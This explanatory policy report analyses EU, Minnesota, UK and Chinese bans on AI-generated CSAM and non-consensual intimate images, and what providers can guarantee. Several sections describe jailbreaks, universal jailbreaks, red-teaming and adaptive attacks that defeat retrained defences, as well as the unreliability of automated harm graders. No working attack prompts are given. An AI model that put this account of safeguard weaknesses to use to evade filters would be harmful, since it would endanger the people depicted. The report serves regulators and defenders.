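# Banning categories of AI output: why no provider can easily guarantee compliance against determined users

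## What would it mean to guarantee that an AI system never produces certain content?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. They learn to do this from very large collections of examples, and the training that lets an image generator produce a realistic beach photograph can also let it produce illegal images. Some lawmakers now ban whole categories of output. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added such a ban to the EU's AI Act, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as the relevant law defines it, and non-consensual intimate material, which means realistic intimate or sexually explicit depictions of an identifiable person who has not consented to them.

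A provider (the company or person that develops an AI system and offers it to others) might want to tell a regulator that its system "does not produce" such material. This statement can be read as at least four different promises. A provider can keep the weakest by working diligently, but it breaks the strongest the first time anyone gets one forbidden picture out of the system.

### From a request to an output

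A generative model learns what to draw from examples, not from rules that a programmer writes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, describes how developers feed examples through layers of simple connected units, and a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") when the model makes mistakes. Whatever inside the model corresponds to a face or a body comes from that adjustment, so there are no lines of code for one category of picture that a programmer could delete. Removing a dangerous capability after training would be ideal, but Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that this "has so far remained elusive technically".

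The same request, sent twice to a trained model, can give two different outputs. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Most image generators start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture that fits the request, so different noise gives a different picture. A provider can switch off the random choice for text and always take the most likely token, but most products leave it on because it makes the answers more varied. A request therefore has a range of possible outputs, each with its own probability, and a user who dislikes one result can ask for another. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, noted in a passage on tampered models that the randomness built into machine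 learning makes verification harder.

The model is also only one part of the system people use. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and other components. A system can include a filter that blocks harmful requests or outputs, and the provider can add account rules and monitoring. Together these may block nearly all of them even if the model itself is poorly defended. But if the provider publishes the model's weights, anyone can run it at home without the filter, and a guarantee about the hosted system does not cover that use.

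### Users who want the forbidden output

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a system from producing forbidden content, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the content out anyway. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) writes the exchange as $y = M_p(x)$, where $x$ is the user's request, $M_p$ the model under protection and $y$ the output. A jailbreak is an $x$ that may look innocent but yields a $y$ that breaks the rules. A method that works across most forbidden requests in a category is called a universal jailbreak. It is a much bigger problem for the provider, because one person can find it and thousands can use it. Jailbreaks exist partly because of what makes language models useful. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) points out that people want models to interpret unfamiliar instructions and develop approaches that nobody specified beforehand. The same responsiveness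 allows the material a model processes to change how the model processes it.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. Shah and colleagues, who write about severe harm to humanity rather than illegal images, point out that outsiders may succeed in misusing a model where the developer's own team failed, because they may put in far more effort. They suggest giving the red team advantages that real attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately loosened setting, and keeping it separate from the people who built the defences, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. Even so, they concede that red-teaming currently measures how difficult the dangerous capability is to reach, and that relating this to overall risk needs more research. Testing for CSAM is also legally complicated, because producing the material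 can be a crime even for a tester. A recital in the European Union's regulation addresses this by including red-teaming to check compliance among the legitimate uses that the ban should not prevent where national law provides a defence.

Many defences that score well in tests fail against adaptive attackers, who change their approach after seeing how the system responds. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) attempted a deliberately trivial task, stopping a language model from ever writing the word "purple". They trained three small models to avoid the word, then trained them further on examples of known attacks. The retrained models avoided the word on every test prompt that carried a new attack of the same kind. When the team rebuilt the attacks against the retrained models, the share of prompts on which the defence held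 dropped to 8.7% for one model, 7.7% for another and zero for the third.

These were small research models whose weights the attackers could read, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a commercial system of 2026. For either kind of system, though, a defence has to succeed against all attacks. Its success rate against any particular attack is therefore, as Kim and colleagues observe, only an upper bound on its real strength.

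### An invented image-editing service

Suppose a company runs an image-editing service that handles 10 million requests a day, 10,000 of them for forbidden images. If its safeguards stop 99.9% of those 10,000, ten a day still succeed, or about 3,650 a year.

The numbers are made up, but services of this kind exist. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes a flood of non-consensual sexualised deepfakes of women and girls on the social network X after Elon Musk's company xAI added picture editing to its chatbot, Grok, in late December 2025.

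The hypothetical service would have to stop about 99.99997% of forbidden requests to cut successes from ten a day to one a year. It cannot do this by refusing everything, because the other 9,990,000 requests each day are ordinary edits that the company wants to serve.

### Four promises

The company could promise to try to prevent the content, or it could promise that the system will never produce it. Civil lawyers have long drawn a similar distinction between an obligation of means and an obligation of result. A surgeon, for example, promises to operate with care but does not promise that the patient will recover.

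**The safeguards duty** requires the provider to make an adequate effort to prevent banned outputs, so a single failure does not by itself breach it. It has no formula because it sets no number for outputs. To show a breach, an inspector would have to examine the provider's conduct. It could be enough to find that the provider had never installed a filter that every competitor runs, or to find an internal message showing that staff knew of a working jailbreak and left it open. This is the weakest of the four promises for someone whose face appears in one of the ten daily images, because the provider may have kept it in full and still produced the image.

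Let $X$ be the set of all possible inputs, $Y$ the set of all possible outputs, and $F \subset Y$ the set of forbidden outputs (Kim and colleagues call it $\mathcal{D}^*$). Let $S(x)$ be the output of the whole system, including its safeguards, for the input $x$. $S(x)$ is random because of sampling. The notation assumes that every output is either in $F$ or outside it. This simplifies the case of intimate images, where the same picture can be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the person in it agreed.

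**The average-rate guarantee** keeps failures below a stated rate $\varepsilon$ over a stated mix of requests $Q$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}\left[\,S(x) \in F\,\right] \le \varepsilon$$

The failure rate depends on $Q$. If $Q$ is the service's whole traffic, the rate is ten in 10 million, or one in a million. If $Q$ contains only the requests that seek forbidden images, the rate is one in a thousand for the same service on the same day. Readers can't interpret a provider's failure rate without knowing the mix of requests it covers.

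One forbidden image is compatible with this promise, as long as $\varepsilon$ is above zero. The observation that would refute it is a measured rate. If the company had promised one failure per million requests and an audit of one full day found 200 forbidden images where the promise allows about ten on average, bad luck would not be a credible explanation. (Closer cases need proper statistics.)

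The average-rate guarantee is weak because attackers do not draw their requests from $Q$. Suppose a jailbreak that works half the time starts to circulate, and 2,000 of the 10,000 people seeking forbidden images adopt it. About 1,000 of them now succeed each day, as do eight of the other 8,000. Daily failures have risen a hundredfold, even though the system has not changed and the guarantee still holds for requests drawn from $Q$.

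**The bounded-attacker guarantee** deals with this by dropping the mix and describing the adversary. Write $\mathcal{A}_B$ for the set of all attackers within some stated bounds $B$ on access, skill and effort. An attacker $A$ in this set sends up to $k$ requests, $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and may choose each one after seeing the replies to the earlier ones. The guarantee is that

$$\Pr\left[\,S(x_i) \in F \text{ for some } i \le k\,\right] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } A \in \mathcal{A}_B$$

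The limit on an attacker's access is the easiest to state. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know a model's architecture and parameters, from black-box attackers, who can only send it queries. Skill and effort are harder to specify, though one can at least count requests, hours or money. Similar definitions exist elsewhere in the field. For attacks that try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data, NIST reports that researchers define the attacker's success through a game between the attacker and a challenger, modelled on cryptography.

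A provider cannot infer this guarantee from its ordinary stop rate. If every forbidden request to the invented service has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. A company that advertised $\delta = 1\%$ for attackers with 100 tries would therefore be wrong, even about an attacker who doesn't adapt.

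To refute the guarantee, a tester has to stay within the bounds $B$ and show a method that succeeds more often than $\delta$ allows. If the company promised 1% and the method succeeds in half of all fresh runs, the promise is false, even if many other methods failed. A single success isn't enough, because it could be within the 1% that the promise allows. Nor does an expert's two-month attack refute a promise that covers only amateurs working for an afternoon. This leaves a loophole, because a provider can always make the promise easier to keep by shrinking $B$.

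**The absolute guarantee** removes the bounds, the mix and the tolerance for failure:

$$\Pr\left[\,S(x) \in F\,\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

A single forbidden output, from any user by any route, disproves the guarantee. The hypothetical service would produce one about every two hours and 24 minutes. No number of days without one could prove the guarantee, because a request of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take $10^{500}$ forms, and real requests can be much longer and include images.

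The absolute guarantee implies both of the weaker promises about behaviour, for any mix of requests and any bounds on the attacker. The bounded-attacker guarantee implies an average-rate guarantee with $\varepsilon = \delta$ if the bounds allow an attacker who sends just one request, chosen at random from $Q$. None of the converse implications holds.

Absolute guarantees are possible in some cases. A system that answers every request with "I don't know" never produces banned content, and Kim and colleagues mention it as the safe but useless extreme. In their experiment on preventing a model from writing the word "purple", training the model and screening its inputs both failed. Discarding any output that contained the word succeeded, because a program can check for a specific word without error. By contrast, no program can determine without error from a photograph whether the person in it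 consented.

### What a ban can be about

A statute that prohibits any AI system from generating a certain kind of image requires the absolute guarantee if a court reads it literally. A ban on a product's purpose instead forbids anyone to offer a system built to make such images, without requiring any guarantee about the system's behaviour. The seller of a "nudification" app breaks a purpose ban by launching the app, even before any customer uploads a picture. The hypothetical editing service does not break the ban, even if it produces 3,650 forbidden images a year, because it was not built to make them.

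The EU's rule for providers combines a purpose ban with a safeguards duty. It applies if generating the material is the system's intended purpose, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) states that "capability alone does not engage the prohibition." The case against the editing service would therefore depend on the quality of its safeguards, not on the ten images a day alone.

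The recitals go part of the way towards a promise about behaviour. They treat measures as adequate if these match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material, which implies an acceptable failure rate but doesn't specify one. Providers should also take account of foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". This roughly limits the attackers a provider has to consider, but sets no figure for their skill or effort. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

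## What do existing bans require of providers?

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) adds two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5(1) of the EU's AI Act. Point (ba) covers non-consensual intimate material, including video and audio. Consent counts only if it is explicit and covers that particular generation. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as defined in a 2011 EU directive.

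Read alone, both points look absolute. They forbid anyone to market, put into service or use "an AI system that generates or manipulates" the material, and they don't mention effort or error. For providers, a new paragraph 1a then narrows them to the purpose ban and the safeguards duty described above. In logical notation, a provider breaks the ban only if

$$I \;\lor\; \big(R \land \neg(P \land C)\big)$$

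$I$ means that producing the material is the system's intended purpose. $R$ means that the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification. $P$ means that the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" that outcome, and $C$ means that it has such safeguards to correct observed or reported misuse.

Safeguards appear only in the second half of the formula, so a system built to produce the material is banned whatever safeguards it has. The article joins prevention and correction with "and", so a provider with an excellent filter still needs a way of acting on complaints. The ban does not cover research. According to recital 12, it applies when providers market a system or put it into service, and it should not stop them from developing the technical ability to generate images.

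### Systems built for the purpose

Under the AI Act's general definition, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider means it for, as shown in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. An advertisement that offers to undress people in photographs is therefore strong evidence against an app. This clause bans systems solely for their intended purpose, so it resembles none of the four promises.

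An adult may lawfully consent to a synthetic intimate image of herself, and a company may lawfully build a service for consenting adults. Under Recital 12, such a company should distribute its system in a way that allows "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent". The company therefore has a separate safeguards duty, which concerns records and identity checks more than the image itself. Point (bb) has no equivalent duty, since a child cannot consent to CSAM.

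### A "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"

Most providers will worry about the second half of the formula, because it can apply to a general-purpose image editor. Under the article, a system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions may make the forbidden outcome foreseeable. An inspector could therefore point to nude photographs in the training data, or to a button that lets users upload a picture of someone else. After xAI's Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images, a company that offers realistic editing of uploaded photographs would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem.

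"Reproducible" is harder to interpret, and neither the article nor its recitals define it. The invented editing service lets through one forbidden request in a thousand, so an inspector who sends one such request will almost certainly get a refusal. If she repeats it a thousand times, and the attempts are independent, she has about a 63% chance of getting the image at least once ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$). It is unclear whether that makes the outcome reproducible.

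On a narrow reading, the image is not reproducible, because nobody can produce it on demand. The clause would then apply only to methods that keep working in fresh runs, and such a method is also the evidence needed to refute a bounded-attacker guarantee. On a wide reading, the image is reproducible because the service keeps producing about ten like it every day. The narrow reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "reproducible". But a victim has little reason to care whether the person who made her image could make it again, so a regulator may prefer the wide reading.

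The words "without requiring significant technical modification" are easy to apply at the extremes. Rewording a request modifies nothing, while retraining an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) on a private collection of images is probably a significant modification. The text sets no threshold for cases in between, such as switching off a filter supplied with downloaded software. It is also unclear whether "significant" refers to how much of the system changes or how much work the change takes. This matters because a little work can sometimes change a model's behaviour a lot.

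This limit is loose as a version of the bounds $B$ in a bounded-attacker guarantee, because an expert who only types requests stays within it no matter how many weeks she spends.

### "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards

The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. A strict reader could take this as close to an absolute guarantee, since a measure that lets ten images a day through has not prevented them. Recital 12 is softer and also accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. However, the EU's Court of Justice treats recitals as aids to interpretation that cannot override an article, so a provider cannot be sure that the softer wording will protect it.

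Recital 14 gives the softer reading more support. In it, the legislators defend the ban as a justified interference with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, partly because providers of systems not intended for the material need only implement "reasonable and adequate" measures. That reason would not hold if the article required perfection. Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, similarly told Soares (2026) that "this is not a strict prohibition", as reported in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*.

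The clause is therefore best read as a safeguards duty, though one that involves evidence about outputs. Recital 12 lists measures a provider could take:

- cleaning the training data
- refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline forbidden requests
- safe prompt design and controls on outputs
- guardrails that screen prompts while the system runs
- classifiers (separate models that label requests or outputs as allowed or forbidden) and filters
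- restrictions on use
- detection of abuse
- a procedure for receiving notices and acting on them

The list is illustrative, and a provider doesn't comply merely by adopting all eight measures. The measures must suit the specific system, and the recital's word "demonstrably" means the provider needs evidence that they work. A provider that adopted all eight without testing them together would have little evidence to show an inspector.

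The recital sets two conditions but leaves unclear how much the second adds to the first. Suppose the best safeguards available anywhere still let a determined user through one time in fifty. A provider that installs them meets the state-of-the-art condition, but the text allows two readings of whether it has also reduced the likelihood "sufficiently". If the word means as far as anyone currently can, the second condition adds little beyond a duty to produce evidence. If it means down to a level that a court considers tolerable, there could be a period in which no provider can lawfully offer a capable image editor.

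The provider must also take into account "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which in the AI Act covers uses outside the intended purpose that result from predictable human behaviour. If a provider wants to rely on an average-rate guarantee, its mix of requests $Q$ therefore has to include requests from people trying to get the forbidden image.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began to apply. They explain how the prohibitions work and supplement the Commission's earlier guidance on prohibited AI practices, according to a Romanian news report, *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*. The draft may still change, and even the final version will not bind the courts, which will have to decide what "reliably" and "sufficiently" require.

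### Correcting misuse

The correction clause concerns what a provider does after its safeguards have failed. It covers misuse that the provider has observed or someone else has reported, and under recital 12 this includes circumvention of the safeguards. A provider may not have broken the ban when a user first finds a jailbreak, but its position is far worse if a victim reports the resulting images and the method still works months later. The article sets no deadline, so an authority would have to judge what was reasonable.

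This clause is the purest example of a safeguards duty in the provider test. It presupposes that forbidden outputs will sometimes occur, which would make no sense if a single output were already a breach. A single output can still matter legally, because a report of it gives the provider something to correct.

How much a provider can correct depends on how it releases the system. A company that runs its model behind a website can change a filter for everyone at once, and recital 12 suggests that companies with this kind of control could also follow up and report cases of misuse, within the limits of privacy law. Once a company has published its model's parameters, however, it cannot recall the copies. The recital allows for this by tying the reasonableness of corrective measures to the system's "release and distribution strategy", with open-source releases as its example. This is realistic,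 but it makes the duty to correct weakest for openly released systems, whose failures last longest.

### Users, fines and enforcers

The AI Act sets a separate, simpler rule for deployers, its term for those who use an AI system under their own authority. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system "for the purpose of" producing the banned material. An advertising agency that retouches holiday photographs with a poorly protected editor does not break the ban, even if the editor once produces an intimate image by accident. The agency does break it if an employee, acting on its behalf, gets around a well-protected editor's safeguards to make such an image, though the editor's provider may have complied in full.

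The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity, so many of those who make these images at home will be subject to criminal law instead. Seck and Maier note that a separate EU directive on violence against women will require member states to criminalise some of this conduct from 2027, but the passage they quote covers people who produce such material and then make it accessible to the public, not those who keep it to themselves.

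The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €700 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks up to €140,000. Companies just above the medium-sized category, which the Act calls small mid-caps, get the lower cap for some other breaches but not for this one. Neither cap depends on how many images the system produced.

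The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities share enforcement. Under recitals 31 and 32, the AI Office generally supervises a system if the same corporate group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Commission also has enforcement powers over AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority will usually supervise a small nudification app that runs on someone else's model. National enforcement may be the weak point, since Soares reported in June 2026 that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban.

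Victims can complain to an authority or go directly to court, The Brussels Times reported. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services. It did so under the Digital Services Act, a separate law that governs online platforms.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification services

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which took effect on 1 August 2026, does not give providers the same protections as the EU text. Anyone who owns or controls a website, application, program or other service must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify an image or video, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. To nudify means to alter or generate an image of an identifiable individual so that it shows an intimate part the original did not show, realistically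 enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that individual.

The statute applies regardless of the service's purpose, what its owner knew or what safeguards were in place. It makes no exception for a person who consents to the picture. Read literally, it requires an absolute guarantee for this kind of image, and the hypothetical editing service would violate the statute each time one got through.

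A provider might try to soften this requirement in two ways, the first of which relies on the word "allow". A company that forbids nudification in its terms, filters for it and closes the accounts of people who attempt it could argue that it does not allow nudification, just as a shop with locks and guards does not allow theft. But the statute doesn't define "allow", and a court could equally hold that a service allows whatever it lets a user do.

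The other is the exemption for services that require "the technical skill of a user". *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary by the Minnesota House's nonpartisan research staff, describes this as the substantial application of technological or artistic skill by a human creator who directs and controls the output. The exemption seems meant for conventional photo-editing software, where the user does the work by hand. But a provider could try to extend it to jailbreaks. If only an expert could defeat its safeguards, the service would arguably require technical skill to nudify an image.

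If a court accepted that argument, Minnesota's absolute ban would become something like a bounded-attacker guarantee, requiring providers to stop only users without substantial skill. But once an expert published a universal jailbreak that others could copy, the service would no longer require much skill from anyone, and providers could lose this protection. A court might also reject the argument at the outset, because the statute defines technical skill in terms of shaping the output, not getting past a filter.

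Minnesota's penalties grow with the number of violations, because the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. At that maximum, ten forbidden images a day would expose the hypothetical service to penalties of $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year, if Minnesota law covered them all. The people depicted can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal costs.

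xAI sued to block the law on 27 July 2026, five days before it took effect. It called the statute an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech" and calculated that a business whose users generated 100,000 such images would face $50 billion in penalties, according to TechSpot. It also argued that the law could catch pictures of shirtless men and harmless images of people in swimwear. The company further claimed that the statute would force it to strip back Grok's image-editing features, as The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI’s bid to block Minnesota’s ban on nudify apps* reported. This last complaint is what one would expect from a provider that faces an absolute duty and cannot promise perfect filtering, because the surest way to comply is to remove the feature.

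Judge Donovan Frank refused to stop the law from taking effect, and on 4 September he also denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The company had waited almost three months after the law was enacted to sue. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes the judge as writing that a company with a genuine fear of such harm would have acted more quickly. He also noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the images.

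The September ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional, or whether a company with serious safeguards breaks it each time one image gets through. Gizmodo reported that Judge Frank called the constitutional questions "complex" and promised to consider them fully. The state's motion to dismiss was still pending when he ruled. The law has still had an effect. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had already changed in Minnesota before the ruling.

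### The UK's offence for CSAM tools

The United Kingdom's approach is closer to the first half of the EU formula, but it uses criminal law and applies at an earlier stage. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", which means a program or other electronic material made or adapted for creating CSAM. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

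The offence applies to individuals as well as companies, and it doesn't depend on any output. A person who retrains an open-weight model for this purpose and keeps it on a laptop commits the offence before generating any images. The EU ban would not apply to that person until they marketed the system or put it into service.

The offence requires little of an ordinary provider. Nobody made or adapted the hypothetical editing service to create CSAM, so the offence does not apply to it, even if some of its ten daily failures are CSAM. The quality of its safeguards doesn't affect this. Other criminal laws cover the making and possession of the images, including by testers. In November 2025 the government proposed amending the same bill to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate such images.

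### China's pass marks

None of these three laws sets a maximum failure rate, but China's security standard for generative AI services does. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued it in February 2024 as technical document TC260-003, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. "GB/T" marks a standard as recommended, not compulsory. In practice this one carries more weight, because providers of public-facing services that can influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and the standard describes what that assessment should cover.

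The 2024 document lists 31 risks. They range from political content to pornography and the violation of a person's rights over their own likeness. It requires a provider to build three collections of test questions and to meet a pass mark on a random sample from each:

| Test | Minimum size of the collection | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the generated answers acceptable? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
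| Does the model refuse what it should refuse? | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does the model answer what it should answer? | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

This is an average-rate guarantee with the values filled in. For the second test, $\varepsilon$ is 5% and $Q$ is the provider's own collection of questions that the model should refuse. A model can answer 15 of 300 such questions and still pass. If the invented editing service stopped exactly 95% of its 10,000 daily requests for forbidden images, it would produce 500 forbidden images a day, fifty times as many as it does now.

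The third test has no equivalent in the EU, Minnesota or UK provisions. It limits over-refusal (blocking lawful and harmless requests), so a provider cannot pass the second test with a model that refuses everything.

This design lets a provider know before launch whether it has passed. But like any guarantee about an average rate, it offers little assurance against attackers who adapt. A provider that writes its own test questions also has an incentive to write easy ones.

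### The designs side by side

The invented editing service, which produces ten forbidden images a day, would fare differently under each type of ban. It would easily meet a 95% refusal threshold, and it would fall outside the UK offence. Under EU law, its compliance would depend on the quality of its safeguards and its response to complaints. On a literal reading of Minnesota's law, it would be in breach every day.

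| Rule | Who is bound | What triggers a breach | Are safeguards a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, intended purpose | Providers | Marketing a system meant to produce the material, or putting it into service | No, though a service for consensual images needs reliable checks of consent |
| EU, foreseeable outcome | Providers | Marketing a system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces the material, or putting it into service, without adequate safeguards | Yes, if they are reasonable and adequate both to prevent the material and to correct misuse |
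| EU, use | Deployers, but not people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity | Using a system for the purpose of producing the material | Not relevant, because the user's purpose decides |
| Minnesota, House File 1606 | Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service | Allowing a user to nudify an image, or doing it for the user | The text provides none; it exempts only services that require a user's technical skill |
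| UK, CSAM image-generators | Anyone, including private individuals | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a tool made or adapted to create CSAM | Not relevant, because the tool's purpose decides |
| China, TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Falling below a pass mark in the security assessment | Only through the test results they produce |

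## Can forbidden content be defined precisely enough to block and test?

Both a fine for each image and a 95% pass mark require someone to decide whether an output is forbidden. On a service with 10 million requests a day, a program usually makes that decision, and it usually sees only the request and the output. That is enough for some categories, but not for non-consensual intimate material, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

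### One photograph, two users

Suppose Anna, an adult, uploads a photograph of herself to the invented editing service and asks for a realistic intimate version. The EU ban allows this because she consents. Later, her former partner uploads the same file with the same instruction but without her consent, and the service happens to start from the same random noise. It produces an identical image, which the ban forbids.

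Other facts can change the answer too. A professional model may have agreed to one picture but not to this one. Or another AI system may have invented the face, in which case there is no identifiable person whose consent is missing.

For intimate images, the set $F$ of forbidden outputs must therefore be redefined as a set of pairs, each made of an output and a state of the world. This gives $F \subset Y \times W$, where $W$ covers the relevant facts about the world, such as who is in the picture and what they agreed to. A filter that sees only the request and the output cannot distinguish Anna's request from her former partner's. If it blocks such requests with probability $b$, it wrongly blocks a share $b$ of the lawful ones and misses a share $1-b$ of the forbidden ones. The two error rates add up to 100%, however much training data the filter has.

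A provider can deal with this problem in two ways, and the first is to collect evidence of consent. Seck and Maier argue that a ban limited to non-consensual imagery requires some form of verification, but warn that it brings privacy risks, particularly for vulnerable groups such as sex workers. The evidence is also imperfect, because a live selfie that matches the uploaded photograph shows who is in front of the camera but not whether someone is coercing them.

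The other way is to block a wider category that a program can detect, such as all realistic intimate images of anyone. This sets $b$ to 1. Anna loses a lawful picture, which many providers would accept with little regret.

Even the wider category has unclear boundaries, because "realistic" and "intimate" are matters of degree. Seck and Maier pointed out that many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis, which the drafts of the EU ban would not necessarily have covered. Apparent age raises a similar difficulty for CSAM. An invented person has no date of birth, so reviewers can only judge how old the figure looks, and careful reviewers may disagree.

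### What the output can and cannot reveal

Some categories are readable from the output alone. The presence of a particular word is the cleanest case. CSAM is much closer to this end than intimate images of adults are, since no agreement by the person shown can make it lawful, although apparent age leaves doubtful cases. (A check on single outputs can still miss a forbidden whole that a user assembles from permitted parts.)

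Non-consensual intimate material depends on outside facts, as Anna's photograph shows. Those facts do exist, however, and a provider could in principle obtain them.

Dual-use information is even harder to define, because its harm depends on what the user does later. An explanation of a software flaw can help an engineer repair it or a criminal exploit it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts cybersecurity requests by five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack is, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users are likely to ask for it. The paper then presents pairs of requests that differ in only one property and explains why a policy might reasonably allow one and block the other.

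A policy based on an estimate about users in general gives testers something to check, but they can only learn whether the system followed the policy, not whether anyone came to harm. Because the policy doesn't judge each user individually, it will turn away some honest engineers and help some criminals even when it works as intended.

### How automated graders decide

Red teams can produce far more outputs than people can read, so they usually pass each output to an automated grader. Some graders are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Others are general language models with written instructions for telling a violation from a harmless answer. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested both types with a yes-or-no question, and computed a score from the probabilities that the grader gave to the two words:

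$$p_{\text{harm}} = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

An attack success rate depends on choices in the labelling instructions that the headline number doesn't show. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, had human labellers score responses from 1 for an outright refusal to 5 for full compliance. It counted everything from 3 upwards as harmful, including partial answers full of caveats and instructions that would fail in practice. Another team could reasonably start at 4, or count only instructions that work, and still call the result an attack success rate.

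Early checks of graders were encouraging. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 95% agreement among three expert labellers, 88% for a grader based on GPT-4, and about 80% for several open alternatives.

Schwinn and colleagues used harder material. They attacked four open-weight models and compared the verdicts of four published graders with 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the graders did only slightly better on average than the 50% expected from guessing. One grader scored 45% on one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% on another's. Averaging the graders' verdicts didn't help much, and on some kinds of request the graders were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

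This result is less damning than it sounds, because the study measures how graders perform only on doubtful outputs. People labelled only outputs that a different grader had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy cases, mostly plain refusals. By the study's counts, people found 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmless, so a flag can be unreliable.

Refusals are much easier to grade than harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts and had two graders label the answers. The graders' estimates of how often models refused harmless prompts had a correlation of 0.990 (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.356 for harmful answers. One grader put one model's failure rate at 0.11%, while the other put it at 1.12%.

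China tests whether a model refuses what it should refuse, and graders can count refusals well. But the EU and Minnesota rules concern the harmful output itself.

### What grader errors do to a reported rate

Let $\theta$ be the true share of tested outputs that are violations. Let $q_1$ be the share of violations that the grader catches, and $q_0$ the share of harmless outputs that it correctly passes. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the grader will then report a rate of

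$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term counts the violations it catches and the second counts its false alarms. Gao's data give realistic values. He tested one dedicated classifier and three small general models against human labels on 596 text outputs. His figures imply that people had labelled 270 of these harmful and 326 harmless. The last two columns below apply the formula to an invented test of 1,000 outputs.

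| Grader | Violations caught, of 270 | Harmless outputs flagged, of 326 | Reported if 300 of 1,000 are violations | Reported if 1 of 1,000 is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 404 | 160 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 282 | 126 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 59 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 22 | 6 |

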